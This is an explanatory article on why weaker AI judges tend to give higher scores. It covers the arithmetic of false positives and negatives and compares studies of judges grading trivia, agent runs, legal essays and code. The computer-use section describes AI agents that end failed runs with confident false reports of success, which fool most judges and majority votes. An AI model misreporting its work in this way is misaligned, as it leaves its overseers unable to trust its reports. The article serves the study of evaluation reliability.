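# Why weaker AI judges give higher scores, and what this does to reported progress

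## How an AI judge produces a score and how errors raise it

An AI judge (also called a grader, verifier or validator) is a language model that scores the output of another model, the generator. Researchers and companies use judges to mark chat replies, legal essays, mathematical proofs and feedback on computer programs, and much of what they publish about the abilities of AI models is an average of a judge's verdicts. If a judge accepts more wrong answers than it rejects right ones, the published score is too high. People usually suspect that weaker judges inflate scores more. Testing this takes some arithmetic, because a judge's error rates and the error in its final score can move in opposite directions.

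### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition in which a language model takes the material under evaluation and a context, usually a prompt template, and generates an evaluation. In practice, the prompt contains the task, the generator's output and some instructions. It may also contain a reference answer (a known correct answer) or a rubric (a written list of scoring requirements). *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, uses a detailed prompt. Each of its three judges gets the essay and a model solution, with instructions to align the two section by section, to assess results, reasoning, structure and statute citations, and to credit a departure from the model solution only where it is legally sound.

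The simplest verdict an AI judge can give is pass or fail. Other judges give points. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the judge compares an answer with a reference and gives 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact alignment. It scores each answer twice, with the two texts in a different order, and the evaluators divide each score by 4 and average the results, so one exact and one partial match give 0.75. A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. The arithmetic is simplest for pass or fail, but Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same equation covers win rates from side-by-side comparisons, and that point scales have similar problems.

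Human grading, the obvious alternative to an AI judge, is slow. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had experts check the feedback that AI models wrote on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Labelling the output of five models took about 200 person-hours, and new models arrive every few weeks. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are almost free to run, but they count words shared with a reference text. They can therefore miss that two good legal essays make the same argument in different words. A language model can read for meaning and grade thousands of answers in an afternoon. Early confidence in the method owed a lot to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

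### The four outcomes of a verdict

Suppose experts or a formal check have settled which answers are correct. Each verdict then falls into one of four cells. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions with official answers, gives the shares for a judge that marked GPT-4o's answers, with human raters supplying the truth:

| | Answer really correct | Answer really wrong |
|---|---|---|
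| Judge accepts | true positive, 61.2% | false positive, 0.9% |
| Judge rejects | false negative, 10.8% | true negative, 27.1% |

Each rate is calculated within one column of the table. Correct answers made up 72.0% of the total, and the judge accepted 61.2 of those 72.0 points, which gives a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.85 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.15. Wrong answers made up 28.0%, and the judge accepted 0.9 of those points, so the false positive rate (FPR) is about 0.03 and the true negative rate (TNR) about 0.97. The FPR is a share of the wrong answers only, so it differs from the 0.9% in the table, which is a share of all answers.

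This judge was strict. It could reject a factually consistent but underspecified answer that a human would have passed, and it reported a pass rate of 62.1% when the true rate was 72.0%.

### How the errors add up to a score

Write *s* for the true pass rate and *p* for the observed one. Correct answers are a share *s* of the total, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them. Wrong answers are the remaining 1 − *s*, and the judge accepts a fraction FPR of those. So

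*p* = *s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × FPR

Inflation is *p* − *s*. Subtracting *s* from both sides, and using the fact that TPR − 1 is the same as −FNR, gives

inflation = (1 − *s*) × FPR − *s* × FNR

A judge raises the score when it accepts wrong answers and lowers it when it rejects right ones. The effect of each kind of error is proportional to the number of answers it can affect, so a judge's errors can raise the score overall when many of the answers are wrong.

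Take a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30, and give it generators of different quality:

| True pass rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Reported score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.270 | 0.365 | +26.5 points |
| 0.40 | 0.380 | 0.180 | 0.560 | +16 points |
| 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.755 | +5.5 points |
| 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.030 | 0.885 | −1.5 points |

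Every row uses the same judge. Its errors add 16 points to the score of a weak generator that is right 40% of the time, and take 1.5 points from a strong one that is right 90% of the time. The judge raises scores when *s* is below FPR / (FPR + FNR) and lowers them when *s* is above it. For this judge, that threshold is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar judge with an FPR of 0.30 and an FNR of 0.10, which puts the threshold at 0.75. The paper also solves the equation for *s*, so anyone who has measured the two error rates can correct the judge's score. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge multiplies every true gap between generators by TPR − FPR, so the 50-point gap between the 40% and 90% generators shrinks to 32.5 points.

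Measured judges can be much worse than the one in the table. Fiedler had the model Mistral Large judge the answers of Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The judge saw the generator's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and had to solve the problem itself. In law, it accepted 86% of the correct answers and 72% of the wrong ones. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.334, but the judge's score was 0.723. The formula predicts about 0.77 from those acceptance rates, which Fiedler measured on a separate third of the questions. In biology, the same judge scored the same generator too low, at 0.699 instead of 0.766, because it rejected a quarter of the correct answers. In engineering, a different judge, Gemma 4 31B, accepted only 11% of the wrong answers but also fewer than half of the correct ones, so a true accuracy of 0.391 was scored as 0.242.

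The judge's two rates vary, although the running example treats them as fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both as generators and as judges. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Weak generators tend to contradict themselves or make superficial mistakes, whereas a strong generator's early mistake carries through an otherwise consistent argument. The running example's least reliable result is therefore that good generators get roughly fair scores. If the running judge's FPR rose to 0.83 on the strong generator, it would report 0.938 for a true 0.90, and the small deflation in the last row of the table would become an inflation of almost 4 points.

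### Why agreement with humans can hide the problem

Evaluators often vouch for a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Agreement equals *s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × TNR, so it too depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. The judge in the running example agrees with the truth on 92.5% of the strong generator's answers and on 80% of the weak one's. Someone who tested it only on the strong generator would think it excellent, even though it accepts three in ten wrong answers, because that generator produces very few of them.

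The Python study is a real example of this. Most of the 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have reached 92.5% agreement. On the same set, a judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 would reach about 91% agreement and inflate the score by only 2 points. If those rates held for a generator that is right 40% of the time, the judge would give it a score of 83%.

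High agreement limits the error in a judge's scores on the set where it was measured, since the observed and true scores cannot differ by more than the share of wrong verdicts. The agreement figure misleads when people apply it to other answers. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) reports judges with more than 90% agreement whose scores were still over 10 points off, presumably because the agreement figure averages over several generators. The paper recommends Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement. One small judge, Llama-3 8B, agreed with humans well over 80% of the time but reached only 59 out of 100 on that measure. Collot and colleagues object that chance-corrected measures also shift when one class of answer is rare, and they prefer TPR and TNR, which are each calculated on one class alone. That seems right, though the rates still need to be measured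 on the generator in question, as Zhou and colleagues caution.

An accurate average doesn't guarantee much either. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge GPT-5.4-mini missed the human reviewers' mean mark by 10.8 points on a typical solution, but its average over all solutions was only 0.01 points below theirs. The reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart, so the judge was hardly an outlier. But its average was right because generous and harsh marks cancelled, much as the errors of the judge in the running example would at a true pass rate of 0.86. On another batch of solutions, they could easily fail to cancel.

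### Two meanings of a less capable judge

A judge may be weak in general, meaning that it is smaller or older, or scores lower on broad benchmarks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges of varying general capability. The small Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the two answers swapped places, while the much stronger MiniMax models did so in 12 to 15%. More capable judges were steadier, but even the best were still affected by the order of the answers, which should not matter.

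A judge may also be weak in the narrower sense that it cannot do the task it is grading. Zhou and colleagues had every judge attempt the same problems 64 times and counted its correct solutions. Over all problems, the judges that were better at solving were also better at grading, as measured by the average of TPR and TNR. On hard mathematics problems, this average levelled off at around 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Zhou and colleagues also cite *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that a judge's performance varies a lot with whether it can answer the question itself.

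A judge can have one of these two kinds of weakness without the other. A model near the top of the general rankings may be unable to solve the problem in front of it, while a small model with the answer in its prompt may not have to solve anything. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), without a rubric "grading turns back into answering, and capability matters again". References don't solve every problem, though. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) states that judges relying only on references inherit whatever the references leave out. A judge that can solve a problem may also still not use that ability when grading. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded answers to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers in the prompt misled it. In their test on ten mathematics questions, it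 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials.

### Does the false positive rate fall, or does inflation?

The suspicion about weak judges combines two claims, that the false positive rate falls as judges become more capable and that score inflation falls too. Inflation depends on the false positive rate, but also on the false negative rate and on how good the generator is.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the judges in the Python study, had the best TNR of all 14 judges, 53.5%, and the worst TPR, 83.8%. On a set where 92.5% of the feedback is valid, those rates produce a score of 0.81. The more gullible judge, with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, would report 0.94, which is much closer to the truth. On a generator that is right 40% of the time, Gemini would be closer, with a score of about 0.61 against 0.83 for the gullible judge. The largest error that any single judge made in that study was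 an underestimate, a score of 75.2% for the generator Qwen Coder Plus where the experts found 92.8%.

Inflation can also disappear without any improvement in judging. If the judge in the running example kept its FPR of 0.30 but began rejecting 45% of correct answers, its score for the 40% generator would be exactly right, even though 36% of its individual verdicts would be wrong.

FPR can fall because a judge guesses less often or because it is less likely to guess "correct". Thakur and colleagues model a judge as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guessing, where its leniency is its chance of guessing "correct". FPR is then the share of answers on which it guesses multiplied by its leniency. Llama-3 70B and the much smaller Mistral 7B were almost equally lenient, at 0.90 and 0.87. But Llama guessed on 13% of answers and Mistral on 30%, which implies FPRs of about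 0.12 and 0.26. Here the stronger judge let fewer errors through because it guessed less often, and it was no stricter when it did guess.

A fair test of whether weaker judges give higher scores therefore has judges of different strength grade the same answers, whose correctness has been established independently. The test measures how often each judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones before comparing the judges' scores.

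## Comparing judges of different strength on the same answers

Few studies run the fair test just described and also publish each judge's errors in both directions. Many report only agreement, which treats a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection alike. The signed error, which is the judge's score minus the true score, is more useful because it is positive for a generous judge and negative for a harsh one. The average size of the errors, ignoring sign, is also needed because generous and harsh scores can cancel out, as they did in *BenGER*.

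### Trivia answers marked by eleven models

Thakur and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2024. Nine models, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, answered the same 400 questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, and humans marked every answer. Eleven language models and two string-matching programs then marked the same answers, using the accepted answers as a reference. On a sample of 1,200 answers, three human annotators each matched the majority verdict about 98.5% of the time, so when a judge disagrees with the human marks, the judge is usually wrong.

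In their guessing model, described earlier, write P_c for the probability that the judge does not have to guess and P_+ for the probability that a guess comes out as "correct". Then

TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

FPR = (1 − P_c) × P_+

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that P_c is TPR − FPR, the factor by which a judge shrinks the true gaps between generators. The false negative rate is (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+). With both error rates put into the earlier formula for inflation, most of the terms cancel:

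inflation = (1 − P_c) × (P_+ − *s*)

The first factor is how often the judge guesses. The second gives the direction of the error, and P_+ is the true pass rate at which a judge's errors cancel out. The model's two parameters can reproduce almost any pair of error rates, so a good fit is no evidence that judges actually guess at random. The model is still useful for separating how often a judge is unsure from which verdict it favors when it is.

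Humans passed 69.75% of all answers. The table lists the judges by P_c and compares the inflation the formula predicts at that pass rate with the inflation in the judges' published scores, averaged over the nine generators.

| Judge | P_c | P_+ | FPR | Predicted inflation | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.54 | +10.7 | +2.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.28 | +1.9 | +15.2 |
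| Llama-3 8B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.27 | +1.6 | +13.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.34 | +9.9 | +9.7 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.06 | −16.2 | +4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.26 | +5.2 | +10.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.23 | +4.5 | +4.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.19 | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.09 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.12 | +2.6 | +2.7 |
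| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.10 | +1.5 | +1.4 |

The earlier contrast between Llama-3 70B and Mistral 7B holds across the table. The share of answers on which the judge has to guess falls as judges get stronger, from 62% for Gemma 2B to 12% or 13% for the best three, but P_+ does not fall steadily.

The formula matches the actual inflation to within about a point for six judges but is far off for the other five, four of which are among the five with the lowest P_c. Llama-3 8B scores 13 points above humans, so it must have accepted at least 13 of the 30 points of wrong answers, or 44% of them, and its FPR cannot be 0.27. Likewise, Mistral's FPR must be at least 0.33, higher than the 0.26 that its P_c and P_+ imply. For these five judges, the score column is safer to use because it is simple subtraction.

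This matters most for JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically to judge. It scored eight of the nine generators above the human mark, so it is a poor counterexample to the claim that weak judges are lenient, even though its P_+ of 0.19 makes it look harsh when in doubt. Gemma 2B is a better counterexample because it was erratic. It scored one generator 17 points too high and another 15.5 too low, and its average error is small only because such errors cancel out. Most of the weak language models were lenient, but a weak judge need not be. The harshest judge that could still rank the generators sensibly was a program that searched for the reference answer inside the reply. It scored the generators almost 15 points too low on average because it cannot recognise a paraphrase.

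Sorting judges by P_c also partly guarantees the result, because P_c includes FPR. Size and release date are independent of P_c, but they track score inflation less closely. Llama-3 inflated scores by 13.3 points at 8B parameters and 2.7 at 70B, while Llama-2 inflated them by 15.2 points at 7B, 4.6 at 13B and 9.7 at 70B. The newer Llama-3.1 8B did as well as Llama-3 70B, a model almost nine times its size.

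Thakur and colleagues also gave the judges dummy answers. One set answered "Yes" to every question, another answered "Sure", and a third repeated the question. The judges usually rejected the repeated questions, but some accepted a significant number of the "Yes" and "Sure" answers. Llama-2 70B was a notable example, although it agreed fairly closely with humans on real answers. The researchers suggest that a judge given an irrelevant answer may instead grade one of the reference answers in its prompt. A fourth set copied a reference answer word for word, and some judges sometimes rejected those copies.

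The best judges caught nearly all the answers that named the wrong person or thing (98% for GPT-4 Turbo and 97% for Llama-3 70B), but they missed most answers that gave only part of what the question asked for, catching 34% and 23%. The human guidelines count these partial answers as wrong, but the humans in *Beyond Case Law* accepted them, which is partly why the judge there looked strict. Some apparent leniency or strictness is therefore disagreement with the humans about what counts as correct.

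### Twenty-seven judges of computer-using agents

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to the right test on recent models. They collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents trying to complete tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators labelled each recording, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents had succeeded in 43% of the runs. Then 27 models judged every run without an answer key, using the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

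The published recall figures give both error rates, and from those one can work out the success rate that each judge would have reported. Here are eleven of the 27:

| Judge | Failed runs accepted (FPR) | Successful runs rejected (FNR) | Reported success rate (true: 43%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.8% | 17.5% | 43% |
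| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.8% | 6.2% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0% | 4.5% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.1% | 0.9% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 74% |

The same recordings would have produced a success rate of 36% or 74%, depending on the judge. The two Qwen models at the bottom of the table strongly support the suspicion that weaker judges give higher scores. They almost never reject a success, and they accept about half of the failures.

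Among the more accurate judges, the link between weakness and leniency mostly disappears. The 14 judges with an overall accuracy above 84% accepted between 11% and 21% of the failed runs, with no clear relation to accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, accepted fewer failed runs than the larger Sonnet 4.6. Twelve of the 13 less accurate judges accepted between 25% and 54% of the failed runs. The exception was GPT-5.2, the strictest judge in the study, which rejected more than a quarter of the successful runs. GPT-5.4-mini's reported success rate was almost exactly right, but only because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections happened to balance at 43%.

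The gap between judges widens again on harder cases. Sun and colleagues built a subset of 284 runs, mostly ones on which annotators had disagreed, and 30% of the runs were successes. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5% of the failures in this subset, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 30.3%. Even the best judge had an overall accuracy of 69.7%, no better than a judge that marked every run a failure. Whether a judge is strong enough therefore depends on the material, and one that seems adequate on routine work can become lenient on failed runs that resemble successes.

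Accepting an incomplete task as complete accounted for two-thirds of all errors and was the most common error for every judge. The judges appear to rely on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed, about three times as many as under any change to the screenshots. A failed run that ends with a confident report of success is therefore hard for them to catch. Stronger judges were better at catching such runs, but they still made about two wrong acceptances for each wrong rejection, compared with three across all judges.

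A judge's leniency also depends on how capable the agent it is judging is. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges assess code patches from 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 software issues, using the projects' own tests to determine which patches failed. The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, as Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics. In a follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent on the same issues, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94. A weak judge tested on weak agents may therefore show a lower FPR than a stronger judge tested on strong ones, so comparing error rates across studies is risky.

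### Judges near the frontier

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) reports both signed and unsigned errors for five leading models. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote 103 questions with rubrics and marked 302 answers from three generators. One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes, whose nicknames come from their red and green colours. An answer earns points for the right names and loses points for specific errors, such as giving the nickname of a different sum. One answer to this question lost enough points to score −70%.

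GPT-5.4 marked 1.1 points below the experts on average. Grok 4.3 marked above them by 2.0 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.3, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.1 and Qwen Plus by 6.6. On a typical answer, though, all five judges were 10 to 13 points above or below the expert's mark. Grok had the largest typical error, but its average was the closest to the experts' among the four lenient judges because its errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

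This is weaker evidence of leniency than "four out of five" suggests. The experts wrote penalty criteria only for errors they had already found in an answer. A judge could reject one of these penalties, which raised the score, but it could not penalise anything the expert had let pass. The judges also did not all mark the same answers, because no model marked answers from its own maker, and only one expert marked each answer. The study shows that strong judges can be either lenient or strict, but it provides little evidence about weaker ones because all five judges are frontier models.

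*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* covers a wider range of judge strength but does not measure leniency. Its eight judges mostly picked the better of two answers, a task in which a judge can't be too generous. The paper does show how much judges are swayed by things that should not matter. When the researchers padded an answer with a harmless stock phrase, the bias towards longer answers was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Less accurate judges also changed their verdicts more often when the researchers swapped the answers. The correlation between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts was −0.957, which is very strong but based on only eight models and one dataset.

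The gains were again concentrated among the smallest models. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in a series, only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B gave a reliable improvement, on two of the four datasets. None of the steps between MiniMax releases did. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found a similar pattern with 16 small judges that had the correct answer in their prompt. At the study's better setting, a 1B model reached 65.5% accuracy, Qwen3-4B 87.8% and the best 14B model 89.6%.

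### Why several weak judges do not make a strong one

An evaluator who cannot afford a strong judge might poll a weak one several times and take the majority. This works if the votes are independent. If each vote is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three votes and 84% with five.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that repeated votes from the same judge were far from independent. On an adversarial dataset, the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes had correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. One vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, three votes 47.5% and five votes 48.2%. Adding independent votes should make a judge that is right less than half the time less accurate, so the textbook effect of voting doesn't explain even this small gain. MiniMax's errors were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, but juries of different models also did worse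 than they would have if their errors were independent.

Sun and colleagues found the same with much stronger judges. A majority vote of three top models beat the best single judge by about one point. At least one judge in the whole pool had the right verdict for 99% of the runs, but voting could not pick it out. Voting therefore won't correct leniency when several judges believe an agent's false report of success, because they will outvote the one that checked.

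### Judges that reject too much

There is also decent evidence that some AI judges are harsh. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with human raters on nine sets of graded texts. On six of the seven sets that used scales with several levels, all three models gave lower average scores than the humans. In a set of essays by English learners, 36.3% of the humans' ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of any model's ratings.

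The makers' more expensive models gave low scores on as many sets as the cheaper ones, so paying for a higher tier did not remove the harshness. This doesn't cleanly test capability, since two of the three expensive models were older than their cheap counterparts. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how good an essay has to be for the top mark, though they present this as exploratory. Findings on essays also differ in direction, as Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a paper that found AI tools typically gave higher marks than people.

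Whether a weak judge is lenient or harsh may depend on what the question asks. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed 33 models on a scale of how readily they see hatefulness in social media comments, using 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human annotations. Less capable models saw it more readily. The correlation between a model's general capability and its threshold for hatefulness was 0.52, so capability accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. If weak models tend to say that whatever they are asked about is present, they will find more merit when grading quality but also more offences when checking for them. Sachdeva and Boudol did not test this explanation, and they offer others, such as changes in how companies train newer models. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a weak judge will be lenient in a safety check, where "yes"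 means a violation.

The clearest case of harshness in real use comes from MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers and students. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 automated checks on the tools' output, each for one kind of failure, such as factual errors or unearned praise. Over six months the checks ran 2.5 million times and reported 140,000 failures. A second AI judge did not confirm 94% of them. That figure alone is weak evidence that the checks were too harsh, because the second judge may have been too lenient.

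Checking individual reports gives more convincing evidence. On a benchmark of 2,482 test cases, the original setup raised 4,002 alarms, of which only 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. Each case went through 21 checks, so the alarms made up 7.7% of all verdicts. Although the judge passed more than 92% of the checks, nearly every alarm was false because real failures were so rare. When the true pass rate is this close to 1, the inflation formula predicts a score that is too low.

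The judge behind those alarms was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not a weak model. The rubrics caused some of the problem, because they often listed many possible faults and any one of them was enough to fail a response. In one incident, a vendor upgraded a judge model and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The investigation found that the product had not got worse. Anyone who assumed that the upgraded judge was closer to the truth would have drawn a false and alarming conclusion from the drop.

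Rohlfs and colleagues responded by choosing a model for each check, softening many of the rubrics, and, in most checks, running the judge several times and raising an alarm only if every run failed the response. The alarms fell to 88, of which 43 were real. The new setup also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a safeguard. Requiring a unanimous fail makes a panel of repeated runs more lenient, so a voting rule can change a judge's bias even where repeated votes add little accuracy. MagicSchool wanted that leniency, but it is probably undesirable in a panel used to produce a published pass rate.

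### How much of leniency is capability?

When judges vary widely in capability, it explains much of the difference in their leniency. The strongest language models accepted wrong work about one-fifth as often as the weakest, both on trivia in 2024 and on computer use in 2026. Above some level of capability, the relation is faint and much smaller than the differences between individual models. Among the better judges of computer use, capability was a poor guide to which judge was more lenient. When recent judges have an answer key in the prompt, their capability and leniency are almost unrelated.

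That level depends on the task. A 4B model is nearly as good as a 14B one at comparing a reply with a known answer. On agent runs that fooled trained annotators, a 235B model accepted almost every failure, and the best judges available to Sun and colleagues accepted three in ten.

Other things, such as the prompt, change leniency by as much as a large step in capability does. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale, all of which were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. But on answers close to the reference, some judges' errors were all false acceptances and others' were all false rejections. Replacing a short prompt with a long one that included examples cut the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. Changing only the model altered 36.5% of the verdicts on ambiguous items.

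Examples in the prompt had a similar effect in *UDHRBench* (2026), where judges look for human rights violations in AI replies. The judge Fanar missed about fourteen violations for each reply it wrongly flagged, and adding a few examples reduced this ratio to about five to one. Grok and Gemini also missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, but another judge wrongly flagged more than it missed.

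Training may matter even more. Sun and colleagues trained a 35B open model on judgments that several strong judges had agreed on, then added a second stage aimed at false reports of success. The resulting judge accepted 13.8% of the failed runs, the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and would have reported a success rate of 45%. Qwen3-VL-30B, which is similar in size but didn't have this training, would have reported 74%. The two models may differ in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap. Still, a small judge can clearly be made strict, and a model's size or general ranking is a poor substitute for measuring its two error rates on the task at hand.

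## How answer keys and rubrics change the need for a strong judge

Giving a judge the correct answer can improve its verdicts more than replacing it with a stronger model. The usual explanation is that a judge can reject an answer only by finding a fault in it, so a judge that can't solve the problem accepts the answer, whereas a judge with an answer key only has to compare two texts. Experiments support much of this explanation, but being unable to solve a problem doesn't by itself make a judge lenient, and judges also accept wrong answers to problems they can solve.

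### What ignorance does to a verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, put the explanation into a simple model. A judge without a key works out its own answer, which is right with probability *c*, and accepts the answer it is grading if the two match. If there are *k* possible answers and the judge's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, then

TPR = *c*

FPR = (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1)

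On four-option questions, a judge that is right 40% of the time accepts 40% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. A judge that is right only 25% of the time, as it would be by guessing, accepts 25% of both, so its verdicts don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Free-text questions have so many possible answers (*k* is very large) that two wrong answers rarely match, so the false positive rate is close to zero. An ignorant judge of this kind would therefore reject nearly everything. The model explains why such a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't explain why the judge accepts so many answers.

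The first part is well supported. Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 73% of the graduate-level science questions in the benchmark GPQA-Diamond and scored 0.76 as a judge of them. On research mathematics, it solved only 8% of the problems, partly because it often reached its length limit before answering, and scored 0.31 as a judge. Three smaller judges solved between 26% and 42% of the science questions, where guessing would give 25%, and all scored about 0.5 as judges.

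Such scores can overstate a judge's ability. Hard questions get more wrong answers, so a judge that marks down every answer to a question that looks hard will seem good at spotting errors. When Chen and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, Claude Sonnet's score on factual questions fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Its mathematics score was close to 0.5 either way.

Krumdick and colleagues found a similar split using human experts as the standard. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and annotators marked 1,200 responses from six AI models to these and to 40 maths and reasoning questions. Five of the models then served as judges, and each agreed less with the annotators on questions it had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.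 With a human expert's answer in the prompt, these figures rose to 0.59 and 0.81. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.54 and 0.56 with the expert's answer, both higher than GPT-4o's figures without it.

*IA como juez* (Blanco, 2026) describes a developer's test of ten cheap and mid-priced models on 90 short problems whose answers a program had computed. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. GPT-5.4 mini solved 53% of the problems and accepted 90% of the wrong answers it judged, while GLM-5 solved 93% and accepted 5%. Overall, the judges accepted 160 of 400 wrong answers, or 40%, with a confidence interval of 22% to 58%.

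Still, a judge may notice a false step in a solution that it could not have written. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and each classified a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving. This is a modest result, since a judge that accepted every step would have matched the solving score, but it does mean that each model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. Zhou and colleagues also found that judges accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, while their rejection of wrong answers did not vary predictably with difficulty. If judges simply accepted answers when they did not know the right one, they should have accepted more wrong answers on the harder problems.

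### The same answers with and without a key

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had three judges grade the same 4,530 answers under different conditions. Only 20.4% of those answers were correct. The questions concern perovskite solar cells, and many ask for a statistic, such as a median, that draws on dozens or hundreds of papers. A program computed the right answers from a database of 45,441 devices, and a judge is unlikely to work them out on its own.

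| Judge | Key in prompt? | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Reported score (true: 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

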